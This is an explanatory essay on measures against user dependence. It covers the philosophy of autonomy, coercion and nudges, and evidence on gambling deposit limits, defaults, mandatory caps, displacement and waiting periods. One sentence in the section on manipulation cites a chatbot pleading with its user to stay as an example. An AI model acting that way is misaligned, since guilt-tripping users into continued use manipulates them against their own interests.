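# Interventions against user dependence and personal autonomy in gambling, games, social platforms and conversational AI

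## Dependence, autonomy and coercion

Interventions against user dependence are measures that companies, regulators or users adopt to help people control how much time or money they spend on a product. They exist in gambling, video games, social media and conversational AI (software that talks with users in ordinary language). A betting site may let customers cap their deposits, a phone may show its owner how long an app has been open, and a government may ban children from playing online games on school nights. The newest of these products are companion chatbots, which people use for a sustained emotional or social relationship.

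The measures differ considerably in how much choice they leave the user. A dismissible message and a lock the user cannot open might both cut an evening's use by an hour, but only the lock overrides the user's decision. Judging these differences requires a few concepts from philosophy and behavioural economics, some of them disputed.

### Dependence

Dependence is use that a person finds hard to control and that displaces things they value. Someone who plays a strategy game for thirty hours a week, enjoys it, and still keeps up a job and friendships is a heavy user but is not dependent. A habit is an action that a familiar cue sets off with little thought, such as opening a news app in the lift. Most habits do little harm, and people can drop them when they decide to. Chosen reliance serves goals that a person has and would defend. For example, a blind person may use a chatbot every day to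 describe photographs and would be much worse off without it.

Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of dependence. A limit that cuts average time by a fifth may have reduced use among people who were content with it, without reaching those who were unhappy with theirs. Recognising dependence on a chatbot is a further problem.

### Autonomy and the desires a person endorses

Autonomy, or self-government, is a person's capacity to act on goals they endorse on reflection, without control or manipulation by others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* entry, it is valuable partly because people do not want to be at war with themselves. A gambler who places a bet while wishing to stop is roughly in that position.

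The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of endorsement in 1971, which course notes from Pomona College summarize. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire, while a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates a second-order desire without the matching volition with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand it, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

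Frankfurt then compares three kinds of addict. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he takes the drug he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The "wanton" addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. In Frankfurt's terms, he takes the drug of his own free will, but his will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. An account lock can serve an unwilling gambler's own wish not to act on his desire to gamble, but locking the account of a gambler who is content with his addiction needs some other justification.

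The account has well-known gaps. If we judge first-order desires by second-order ones, it is unclear why we should not judge those by third-order ones, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered this regress by appealing to "decisive commitments" and later by appealing to a person's satisfaction with their motives. The higher-order desire is also not always the wiser one. A person who has learned to regard all leisure as a vice may be freer when playing a game than when acting on that belief. Endorsement is still the best available test of whose goal a measure serves, provided one also asks where the endorsement came from.

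### Coercion

Coercion is removing an option, or attaching a penalty to it that makes refusal unreasonable, without the person's consent. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which works by force, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. Modern philosophers have concentrated on threats, largely because of a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, a simplified version of his account holds that P coerces Q when P, aiming to keep Q from doing A, credibly tells Q that doing A will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and Q refrains partly to avoid that consequence.

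Ordinary offers have a similar structure to threats, so Nozick distinguished them using a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise be in. A victim who refuses a robber's demand will end up worse off than the baseline, while a customer who refuses to pay a travel agent simply goes without the holiday. But the baseline can be what normally happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day, then promises to skip one beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is how the slave ought to be treated. When the two baselines conflict in this way, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers.

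In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer defined coercion using a moral baseline. He considered a proposal coercive if it threatens to make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating a right, and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in.

Suppose a law requires a video platform to close at midnight. Viewers are worse off than before the law, but people will disagree about whether they are worse off than they ought to be, because that depends on whether adults have a right to watch videos at one in the morning. It is simpler to call the closure coercive because it removes an option without consent, and to ask separately whether it is justified. Moralised definitions like Wertheimer's tie coercion to wrongdoing, so they leave little room for justified coercion such as ordinary law enforcement.

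Wertheimer's requirement that the person have no reasonable alternative is still worth keeping because it sets a threshold. A ten-second pause before an app opens is a burden, but it doesn't leave the user without a choice. Burdens can also be psychological. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of their weight, and Kiener reports an argument that the shame this triggers in some people may be severe enough to be coercive. A message about screen time could cause milder shame.

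### Paternalism and self-binding

Paternalism is interference with a person, against their will, on the ground that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry illustrates two forms with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop the man only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Rules can also restrict one group to protect another. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who accept the risk, and a rule against autoplay similarly restricts the platform to protect viewers.

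Some defenders of paternalism appeal to autonomy itself. Mill argued that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose the freedom to make later choices. Others argue that people would agree in advance to seat belt laws because they know they tend to favor present benefits over future ones (economists study a form of this as present bias).

A restriction that someone requests for themselves needs no such defence. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later pleas for release. The social theorist Jon Elster (2009), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, calls such acts precommitment or self-binding, and such arrangements are also called commitment devices. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), a chapter in the same book, lists passion, changes in preferences,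 and inconsistency over time as things people guard against. They do so by removing options, making them harder or more expensive to choose, delaying access to them, or keeping themselves unaware that they exist. Each method has a digital counterpart, from closing a betting account to muting notifications.

In Frankfurt's terms, Ulysses uses the rope to carry out a second-order volition. In *Ulysses' will*, Paglieri counts such external constraints as self-control, though not as willpower. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) describes a question he puts to his graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The man at the mast, begging to be freed, is also Ulysses. The case for obeying the earlier order is that Ulysses gave it calmly and with accurate information about the danger, foresaw his plea, and would be untied once the ship had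 passed. The case is weaker for enforcing a permanent ban that someone requests during a night of remorse.

Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast, but he also stopped his rowers' ears with wax, a restraint he chose for them. Similarly, when a regulator applies a limit to everyone, it restricts people who did not choose it, even if many users want that limit for themselves.

### Defaults and nudges

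A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made an influential case that a default can steer people without coercing them. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) starts with a cafeteria whose director finds that the order of the food affects what customers take. The director has to choose some order, and could pick one that is good for the customers, one at random, or one that makes them as fat as possible. Few people would recommend anything but the first. One study of American workplace pensions found that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent when employers signed up new staff automatically, leaving them free to opt out. Thaler and Sunstein called this approach libertarian paternalism, and later used the word "nudge" for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably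 changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives.

Someone must set a default, but they still owe a reason for the one they choose. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a counterexample to the argument from inevitability. Some jostling is unavoidable on a packed subway car, but that does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door. On a video platform, the need for a reason applies to the company as well as to anyone who would change its default, because a company that ships its app with autoplay on is already steering users.

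Thaler and Sunstein suggest setting the default to what most people would choose if they had to decide, requiring an explicit choice, or using the default that the fewest people opt out of. The last approach is the least convincing because, by their own account, much of a default's power comes from inertia, and opt-out counts don't distinguish users who are satisfied with a default from those who stay with it through inertia.

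### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's central standard is that a nudge should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) explains this standard through examples. Luke, who has heart disease, forgets his medication and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. He already has a clear preference, and the texts help him act on it. Joan, a student who knows she has a self-control problem with drinking, cuts back after her university publicises how little most students drink, and she welcomes the help. Mary's insurer enrols her in a cheap health plan and she likes it, but she would have liked an expensive plan just as much if she had been enrolled in that instead. Her case is harder because both defaults meet the standard, and Sunstein accepts that someone must then assess her welfare directly.

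In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) examines cases like Mary's. For example, a patient agrees to an operation after the doctor stresses its benefits, and is happy with the decision. Shortly before surgery, he reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. His judgement depends on the framing, so the doctor cannot use it to decide which framing to choose.

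Sugden accepts the test for people like Joan but doubts that they are common. Sunstein had asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden replied that the question covered every part of life and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He preferred to count how many people adopt tools to restrain themselves, and cited a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900, which is evidence of real demand, but we cannot tell from it how many of the other customers have no problem and how many have one but never press the button.

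The dispute matters less for dependent users than for everyone else. Dependence includes the person's own difficulty with control, so a measure that reaches only dependent people will mostly reach people like Joan, whose case Sunstein and Sugden agree on. A default for all users also reaches many people like Mary, whose case they disagree on.

Manipulation is a separate worry. One influential account defines it as hidden influence, which fits framing effects but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are not hidden. A measure or product can therefore be manipulative even when its influence is open, as when a chatbot pleads with its user to stay. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, adds that nudged people may reason well and still serve the designer's ends. By contrast, the *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that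 only a very stretched definition would make warning labels or opt-out rules manipulative.

### Five measures, and what lies beyond them

| Measure | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | A small added cost in time or effort before an action | A cafeteria moves desserts to a separate counter, so diners must get up to fetch one |
| Usage reminder | A message about time or money spent, or a suggestion to stop, that the user can dismiss | A phone shows its owner the week's screen time |
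| Cooling-off period | A required wait before a risky choice takes effect | A bank waits a day before raising a card's spending limit |
| Opt-in limit | A cap on time or money that applies only if the user sets it | A customer caps their own card at a weekly sum |
| Changed default | A new setting that applies unless the user changes it | An employer enrols new staff in the pension plan and lets them leave |

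All five leave the final decision with the user, although a cooling-off period postpones it. They can also be combined. For example, an opt-in limit does little to restrain a user who can lift it in a second, but requiring a day's wait before any increase brings it closer to a commitment that the user can't undo on impulse.

Mandatory limits are stricter than these measures because the user cannot decline the cap, even if they can choose its size. Bans go further and remove the activity. But a strict measure can still be the user's choice. Self-exclusion, in which the user asks to be barred from a service for a fixed period, is as strict as a ban while it lasts.

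### Four questions for each case

1. Who chose the restriction? It may be the user, the company, a regulator or a parent. A user's own choice counts for most when the user made it calmly and with good information.

2. Can the person refuse or undo it, and at what cost? A few seconds' delay is a different thing from a week's wait or the loss of an account. The cost can also run the wrong way, as when a company makes leaving harder than it needs to be, a practice that Sunstein and others call "sludge".

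3. Is it open about what it does? Users may see a feature without knowing that someone designed it to change their behaviour, or know its purpose without knowing how it works. Cigarette warnings make their purpose plain. The order of food in a cafeteria does not.

4. Does it serve a goal the person endorses? For someone struggling to cut down, the answer may be plain. For contented users it may be no, and where the measure itself shapes their opinion, asking them afterwards settles little.

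The answers can differ. An adult who sets a midnight lock for a month may be exercising autonomy, even though the lock is hard to undo. A law that imposes the same lock is transparent and may serve what many people want, but it coerces those who disagree.

Minors need separate treatment. Mill placed the burden of justification on anyone who would interfere with an adult of sound mind, and reversed it for children. The *Coercion* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark on child labour that freedom of contract for children is "but another word for freedom of coercion", since adults can compel whatever the law lets a child agree to. Frankfurt counts young children among the wantons, who have no second-order volitions, so on his account there is no point in asking what goals a six-year-old endorses on reflection. Asking a sixteen-year-old is more reasonable, but neither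 philosopher's account sets the age at which the answer should begin to count. Often a parent, rather than the child under the limit, gives consent. A cap that would coerce an adult may be acceptable for a child, but its success with children would be weak grounds for imposing it on adults.

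## Deposit limits in online gambling

A deposit limit caps how much money a customer can pay into a gambling account in a day, a week or a month. When deposits reach the cap, the site blocks more until the period restarts or the customer raises the limit. Lowering the limit takes effect almost immediately, while raising it involves a wait, from 24 hours in Britain to seven days in Germany.

The British Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* (2025) distinguishes a gross deposit limit, which caps payments into the account, from a net deposit limit, which caps payments in minus withdrawals. A loss limit caps stakes minus winnings.

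Suppose a customer with a monthly limit of £100 deposits £100, wins £150 and withdraws the winnings. Under a gross deposit limit, she can bet the £100 still in her account but can't deposit any more that month. Under a net deposit limit, she can deposit another £150, because she has withdrawn £50 more than she deposited. Under a loss limit, she can lose £250 before the site stops her, because she is £150 ahead. The gross limit is the strictest of the three for anyone who withdraws winnings, but it doesn't stop customers from betting winnings they leave in the account.

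Deposit limits can be opt-in, default or mandatory. A default limit is usually an amount already filled in on the form. Some sites also prompt customers to set a limit. With a forced choice, customers must either set one or decline before they can bet. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared the laws of 30 European countries as of autumn 2024. Eleven countries had some mandatory limit, but only seven had a legal maximum for any financial limit. Without a maximum, a mandatory limit may not restrain anyone, since some operators have let customers choose limits of millions of euros a month.

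### Who sets a limit, and who keeps it

Most customers do not set a deposit limit when it is optional. *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use by Australian Online Gambling* (Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury, 2021) covers the account records of 39,853 customers of six Australian betting sites from July 2018 to June 2019. About 83 percent used no protection tool, and 16 percent used a deposit limit. An industry body paid for part of the work, and its members supplied the data. Surveys tend to give higher figures, perhaps because people who answer surveys about gambling are not typical customers. In an earlier Australian survey, 24.5 percent of respondents said they used deposit limits.

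Low uptake is not necessarily a failure, because many customers may have no use for a cap. The median customer in the Australian records bet on 12 days in the year and lost about 66 Australian dollars. Limits need to reach people who lose more than they want to, but the records offer only slight evidence that they do. Customers who placed many bets a day were somewhat more likely to set a limit, but on most measures customers who set limits looked much like those who used no tool.

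Many limits were also loose. The median daily limit was 100 dollars, which allows deposits of about 3,000 dollars a month. The median weekly limit was also 100 dollars and the median monthly limit was 108, so customers may have picked a round number and given little thought to the period.

Among customers who changed their deposit limit, the most common change was to raise it. According to the University of Sydney, the researchers' university, about half of those who set a limit left it alone, one in four made it less restrictive, and one in eight lowered or removed it. Customers raised or removed limits even though these changes took two weeks to come into force. Account records can't show whether a customer who loosened a limit after two weeks had reconsidered calmly or had wanted to bet more the whole time.

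In May 2019 the Australian government made the forced choice compulsory. Five of the six sites already used some form of it. At the sixth, the number of limits customers set that month was 3,496 percent above the average of the previous ten months, but this figure comes from a sample of only 850 customers and counts limits, not money. At the other five sites, the share of customers who set limits but used no stronger tool ranged from about 1 percent to 27 percent, so the way a site presents the choice may matter as much as the requirement to offer it.

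### Prompts and money lost

A randomised trial on the website of Paf, a publicly governed gambling company from the Åland Islands in Finland, tested whether prompting customers to set a deposit limit reduces their losses as well as making them more likely to set one. From 2016, the site randomly assigned new customers to four groups. Three groups saw the prompt, either during registration, just before their first deposit or just after it. The fourth saw no prompt but could find the tool in the settings. Researchers then spent 90 days following 4,328 customers who mainly played slots.

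The prompts increased the share of customers who set a deposit limit, from 6.5 percent in the unprompted group to 45 percent of those asked at registration, 39 percent of those asked before their first deposit and 22 percent of those asked after it. However, the prompted and unprompted groups had the same proportion of customers with a net loss, and the size of their losses did not differ significantly. The result was similar among the 10 percent who played most often.

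Several things could explain this. Around a third of prompted customers who set a limit later raised or removed it, after a seven-day wait. Others stopped gambling on the site almost immediately. The median customer played on three days, so a cap on later deposits could have little effect. Customers who set a limit when prompted before depositing, and kept it, lost less than those who set none, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

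The trial does not rule out a small benefit. The range of plausible effects among losing customers, converted from the researchers' logarithmic scale, runs from losses about 20 percent lower to about 7 percent higher. Prompting raised the share of customers with a limit by about 29 percentage points. If each of these additional customers had lost a tenth less because of the limit, average losses would have fallen by roughly 3 percent, too little for a trial of this size to detect. Paf also funded the lead researcher's doctoral position, although it took no part in the analysis.

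A second trial, in Australia, tested whether text messages could persuade people who had already turned down deposit limits to set one. Hing, Browne and colleagues (2022) report it in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*. The trial took place under the forced-choice rule, which officials call an opt-out scheme. The researchers first surveyed 3,141 regular bettors to find the most appealing message, then sent it weekly or fortnightly for four weeks to some participants in a separate trial. The messages had no detectable effect on whether people set a limit. Among people without a deposit limit, 18 percent set one during the four weeks whether or not they received messages, probably because the opening survey had made them think about their betting.

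Those new limits did not reduce spending or harm either, and people who set one were more likely to increase their deposits. This finding is weak on its own, because the figures are self-reported and only 77 people set a new deposit limit. One possible reason for it is that many bettors set limits so high that they only block unusually large deposits. In the same survey, among bettors who already had a deposit limit at the start of the trial, 54 percent had set it to at least double their usual deposit and 14 percent to at least ten times as much.

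An earlier study by Heirene and Gainsbury did find that customers who set a limit after receiving a message cut their spending more than a comparison group did, though not among the heaviest gamblers. But as Hing and colleagues point out, only 161 of the 26,560 customers set a new limit, and this small, self-selected group may have been ready to cut down anyway.

### Large numbers in the menu

Customers may set deposit limits too high to restrict their deposits partly because of the design of the form they fill in. People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which is known as anchoring. British betting sites used to offer deposit limits in a drop-down menu where the amounts could be as high as £100,000, which made a limit of £500 look low.

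The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, worked with the betting company bet365 in spring 2020 to test whether the way customers are asked to set a deposit limit affects the amount they choose. The company invited 45,000 existing customers without a limit to set one, and randomly showed them the usual menu of amounts, a menu with lower amounts, or an empty box to type an amount in. Compared with customers who saw the usual menu, those who saw the lower amounts chose limits 45 percent lower, and those who saw the empty box chose limits 46 percent lower.

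The effect on deposits was much less certain. Among customers who set a limit, deposits over the next 30 days were an estimated 4 percent lower with the smaller amounts and 18 percent lower with the empty box, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 1,731 people, or 4 percent of those invited, had set a limit. Across the roughly 43,000 customers with recorded deposits, the average was £399 with the usual menu, £423 with the lower amounts and £402 with the empty box. When so few customers set a limit, a better form can hardly change a company's total deposits. New customers are easier to reach, and bet365 told the team that about half of them set a limit when they register.

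The Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools* (2021) also tested a way to make the limit feel more like a promise. Some customers could record a personal reason for their limit and later received reminders of it. Fewer of them set limits than customers who saw the ordinary tool. Those who did chose lower amounts on average, but perhaps only because the extra step put off people who would have chosen high ones.

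A default amount goes further than an empty box. In a later simulation, the Behavioural Insights Team asked 2,114 British adults to set a limit on one of four mock screens:

| Screen | Average limit chosen |
|---|---|
| Optional limit, empty box | £77 |
| Mandatory limit, empty box | £80 |
| Mandatory limit, £50 filled in | £62 |
| Mandatory limit, £50 filled in, extra step to change it | £57 |

Filling in £50 as the default lowered the limits people set, but making a limit mandatory did not by itself. The figure for the optional screen excludes the 10 percent of people who set no limit there. About seven in ten people who saw a default said that deposit limits would make them feel more secure, so the suggested amount does not seem to have caused much resentment. But nobody in the simulation was gambling, and a person who accepts £50 on a mock screen gives up nothing. According to the team,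 about one in five real British gambling accounts has a deposit limit, and more than a third of those limits exceed £50,000.

### Spending limits at the bank

A bank spending limit caps how much a customer can spend on gambling from an account or card in a month. Unlike a limit at a betting site, it covers every operator the customer pays from that account or card. Most British banks offer a gambling block, which stops all gambling payments, but in 2023 only two offered a spending limit.

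Offering spending limits alongside a gambling block may lead fewer people at moderate or high risk of gambling harm to use the block. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023), 6,049 British gamblers used a mock banking app that offered either a block alone or a block and one of four kinds of spending limit. Among people at no or low risk, 22 percent used the block when it was the only tool, and 34 to 39 percent used one tool or the other when they had both. Among people at moderate or high risk, total use was about the same in both cases, but 37 percent chose the block when it was the only tool, and only 17 to 21 percent did when they could choose a limit instead.

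It is unclear whether that switch leaves people worse off. Someone who wants to bet no more than £30 a month can do exactly that with a limit, but only crudely with a block. Someone who wants to stop but chooses a limit because it is easier to accept may be worse off. Fewer than half of the participants could correctly say what the spending limit did, so it is harder to treat their choices as considered. The choices were also hypothetical, and the comparison by risk group was exploratory. A £30 default again lowered the limits people chose, from an average of £123 to about £91, and about a third of those who set a limit kept the default.

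### What a default could add

Default limits can reduce total losses more than opt-in limits because more customers end up with one. In an invented example, 100 customers each lose £100 a month, or £10,000 in total. If 20 opt in to a limit and each then loses 10 percent less, total losses fall by £200, or 2 percent. If everyone starts with a default limit, 80 keep it, and it has the same effect on each of them, total losses fall by £800, or 8 percent. In general, the percentage fall in total losses is the share of losses that belongs to people with a limit, multiplied by the percentage fall in their combined losses.

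This assumes that everyone loses the same amount, but losses vary widely. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, an analysis of account records for 40,000 customers of the Norwegian monopoly Norsk Tipping, found that for several products the top 5 percent of players accounted for more than half of net losses. Suppose five of the 100 customers account for half of the £10,000. If all five reject the default, the 80 who keep it account for only 42 percent of losses, and the total falls by about 4 percent. If the same five are among the 20 who opt in, those 20 account for 58 percent of losses, and the total falls by nearly 6 percent, so the default reduces losses less than the opt-in limit it replaced.

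That reversal is an extreme case, but part of it is realistic. In the Australian trial's opening survey, 40 percent of problem gamblers had a deposit limit, compared with 18 percent of people without gambling problems. However, heavy gamblers are also the people most likely to need a limit they can't exceed, and the figures above apply only if gamblers stay within their limits.

The example also assumes that a limit works equally well on people who never chose it. A cap of £50 a month doesn't affect someone who loses £20. If the 60 extra people who hold a limit only because it was the default lose as much as before, the fall in losses goes back to 2 percent. The Paf trial gives some reason to expect this, since its prompts led to many new limits without a detectable change in losses. The calculation also leaves out other sites. If half of the money that customers stop losing on one site is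 lost on another, the total fall is 4 percent rather than 8.

### Mandatory limits and play elsewhere

A mandatory deposit limit with a real ceiling avoids the problem of low uptake but makes gamblers more likely to move their play to other operators (displacement). The evidence comes from four countries, and none of it is from a randomised trial.

In July 2020, Sweden capped deposits for online casino games at 5,000 kronor (about 560 US dollars) a week over fears that people would gamble more during the pandemic. The cap applied to each operator separately. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) reports a survey of 619 customers who had hit the cap at the state-owned company Svenska Spel. Of the 372 who knew about the cap, 39 percent said their total gambling had fallen, 47 percent said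 it had stayed about the same and 8 percent said it had risen. But 83 percent had played casino games, poker or bingo with more than one operator since the cap began. Among moderate-risk and problem gamblers, 42 percent said they had played more online casino games elsewhere, compared with 19 percent of the others.

The gamblers at risk were also more likely to approve of the cap (56 percent, against 42 percent of the others). Many of them apparently welcomed a restriction that they, or people like them, went on to evade. Their position resembles that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and it suggests that a cap with an obvious workaround fails the people who most want it. The operator ran the survey itself, and fewer than one in five of the customers it could have contacted took part, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

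Two monopolies run legal online gambling in Norway, so one company's limit covers most of the legal market. Each monopoly caps losses at 20,000 kroner a month (about €1,700), with a lower cap of 7,500 kroner for online casino games. In *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers about its monthly loss limit. Four-fifths viewed it favourably, and very few said they had played with other operators after reaching their limit. However, the survey was unlikely to include people who had left for foreign sites. Another Norwegian study, from 2019, found that problem gamblers produced 17 percent of turnover on legal gambling but 46 percent of turnover at foreign companies. A survey of a monopoly's customers could therefore easily miss them, although these figures do not show that the limit sent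 them abroad.

The Norwegian ceiling is also too high to constrain most people. Among 104,413 customers of the other monopoly, Norsk Rikstoto, 67 percent had set a loss limit of 5,000 kroner or less, according to *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*. Customers with higher limits were generally spending more two years later, but this may be because people who intend to spend more choose higher limits.

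The best data on how deposit limits affect gambling losses come from the Netherlands. Since October 2024, Dutch customers have had to contact the operator if they want a deposit limit above €350 a month. The regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, also expects operators to block further deposits once a customer's net deposits pass €700 in a month, unless the customer can afford more. Both thresholds are lower for young adults. Its *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026) compares the eight months before and after the change. The average monthly loss per account fell 31 percent, from €116 to €81, and the share of accounts losing more than €1,000 in a month fell from 3.9 to 0.9 percent. A tax increase in January 2025 may have contributed, but operators' revenue had already dropped sharply in October.

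These are losses per account, and the average Dutch player has about two and a half accounts. The regulator can't link them, so a player who reaches €700 on one site and continues on another appears in the data as two players with moderate losses. The number of active accounts grew faster after the change, and total revenue fell by only 16 percent between September 2024 and May 2025. The regulator later said the net deposit limit had probably caused the growth in accounts, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*.

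Some gambling also left the legal market. Google searches for illegal gambling sites rose by 23 percent after the change. Focus Gaming News reports that about 91 percent of players used only legal sites in the second half of 2025, but legal sites received only 53 percent of the money, so the other 9 percent of players must account for the remaining 47 percent. The trade outlet SBC News (2025) reported that legal sites' share of the money was 51 percent at the end of 2024 and 49 percent in early 2025. The rules almost certainly reduced large losses at licensed sites. How much they reduced total losses is unknown, and the reduction could be very small for the heaviest gamblers.

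Germany uses a central register to add up each customer's deposits across nearly all licensed sites and stop them at €1,000 a month. New customers choose a limit without being shown the maximum, so it doesn't anchor their choice, and see it only if they enter a higher amount. The law allows limits of up to €10,000, and in rare cases €30,000, subject to conditions including proof of financial standing and closer monitoring. SBC News (2026) reported in July that the €1,000 limit was still in force.

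Exceptions to the deposit limit have proved easier to get than the law suggests. After a court settlement, German states let operators rely on a query to the credit agency Schufa (SBC News, 2025). The University of Hohenheim's *Newsletter April 2025* (2025) points out that Schufa holds no information on income or assets. In a broadcaster's test, a student worker earning about €1,000 a month used such a query to raise his limit to €10,000 within seconds.

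It is still unclear whether the German limit reduces harm. Marionneau and colleagues call for an evaluation, but isolating the limit's effect will be difficult because most online gambling was illegal in Germany until July 2021, when the law that created the limit took effect. SBC News (2026) quotes an assessment that high-value play continues to move to unregulated sites. Without a comparable earlier period, nobody can say how much of this shift the limit caused.

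### The British rules in 2026

Britain requires online gambling customers to choose whether to set a limit, rather than imposing a cap on everyone. Since 31 October 2025, operators have had to ask new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. Setting one is the default, and customers who decline must confirm that they want no limit. Williams (2025), a policy manager at the Gambling Commission, explains in the blog post *Changes to customer-led tools* that customers type the amount into an empty box, which operators may not fill in or accompany with a suggested figure. Customers with a limit get a reminder to review their account at least every six months, and those without one get a prompt at least once a year.

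Further rules took effect on 30 September 2026, three months later than planned. Operators must now offer a gross deposit limit, display it at least as prominently as any other kind, and reserve the name "deposit limit" for it, according to the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026). Separate checks on whether heavy spenders can afford their losses remained undecided in May 2026, according to SBC News' *Commission pushes back deposit limit deadline in midst of UK affordability debate* (2026).

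The empty box follows the bet365 trial, but by banning suggested amounts the Commission rejects the Behavioural Insights Team's later advice to give everyone a default. It does not want to steer customers towards a limit that is wrong for them. The ban protects people whose sensible limit is £20 as well as those who can comfortably spend £500. However, it also rules out the only feature that lowered chosen limits more than an empty box did in the simulation. The simulation did not measure losses, so the Commission's caution is reasonable for now.

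### Whose limit is it?

The four questions from the previous section separate the versions more clearly than their effects do.

| Version | Who chose it? | Can the customer refuse or undo it? | Is it open about its purpose? | Does it serve a goal the customer endorses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in limit, at a site or a bank | The customer | Yes, usually after a wait | Yes | Usually, if the customer set it calmly |
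| Prompt or forced choice | The customer, when asked | Yes, by declining | Yes | Yes for those who pick a meaningful figure; others may just want to get past the screen |
| Default amount | The operator or regulator, unless the customer changes it | Yes, in a step or two | Only if the screen explains where the figure comes from | Unclear for people who keep it through inertia |
| Mandatory limit with a ceiling | The regulator or legislature | No, except by qualifying for a higher limit | Yes | Yes for many, no for others |

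The old drop-down menu left every option open, but few customers would have guessed that the £100,000 entry at the bottom of the list was raising the limit they chose. Replacing the menu with an empty box removes that influence without restricting their choices, so it is hard to object to on grounds of autonomy, even though its effect on losses is unproven.

A mandatory limit coerces the customers who would refuse it. Four-fifths of Norwegian customers approve, which counts in its favour, but their approval does not amount to consent from the rest. *One size does not fit all* argues that a single loss limit may be too loose for people on low incomes and too strict for people on high ones, and proposes limits based on income. Income-based limits would match the harm more closely, but customers would have to disclose their finances to a gambling company or a regulator, and would still have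 no right to refuse the limit.

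## Waiting periods, forced breaks and self-exclusion in gambling

Gambling rules use delay in three ways. A customer who raises a deposit limit has to wait before the higher limit takes effect. Some sites stop play for a few minutes after a long session. A person can also ask every licensed company in a country to refuse their bets for months or years. All three are based on the assumption that an urge to gamble will fade sooner than a considered wish. Customers choose the deposit limit and the exclusion, but not the break in play.

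### Why loosening takes longer than tightening

Most deposit limits can be tightened immediately but loosened only after a wait. To see why, suppose Dana sets a weekly limit of £100 on Sunday, reaches it by Friday night and wants to deposit more. The excitement of another evening's betting is worth 60 points to her, but the money trouble that follows is worth minus 100. On Sunday both were in the future, so the trouble outweighed the excitement and she decided against betting more. On Friday, present bias leads her to count anything that isn't immediate at half its value. The excitement still counts as 60 but the trouble only as 50, so without a wait she would raise the limit and bet.

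With a 24-hour wait, she couldn't use a higher limit requested on Friday until Saturday night, so the excitement would be delayed too. She therefore halves both figures. The excitement now counts for 30 against 50, so she has no reason to ask for the increase.

The rule still lets her change her mind. If a pay rise reduces the trouble to 40, she compares 30 with 20, asks for a higher limit, and gets it a day later. The wait stops only those changes of mind that depend on getting the reward immediately.

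Tightening a limit needs no waiting period because a mistake does little harm. If Dana lowers her limit out of remorse, she misses some betting until she can raise it again, but if she raises it while excited, she may lose money she can't get back. A delay before lowering would also give the urge to gamble time to return before the lower limit took effect.

Most British banks also make customers who switch off a gambling block wait 48 or 72 hours before gambling payments go through again, according to Gamstop (2026), which runs Britain's online self-exclusion register. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) describes a stricter version of this rule for Australia's register. People on the register can extend their exclusion online at any time. To end it early, they must normally have been excluded for at least three months. They must also discuss the decision with a counsellor,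 psychologist or general practitioner, sign a statutory declaration that they have done so, and then wait seven more days.

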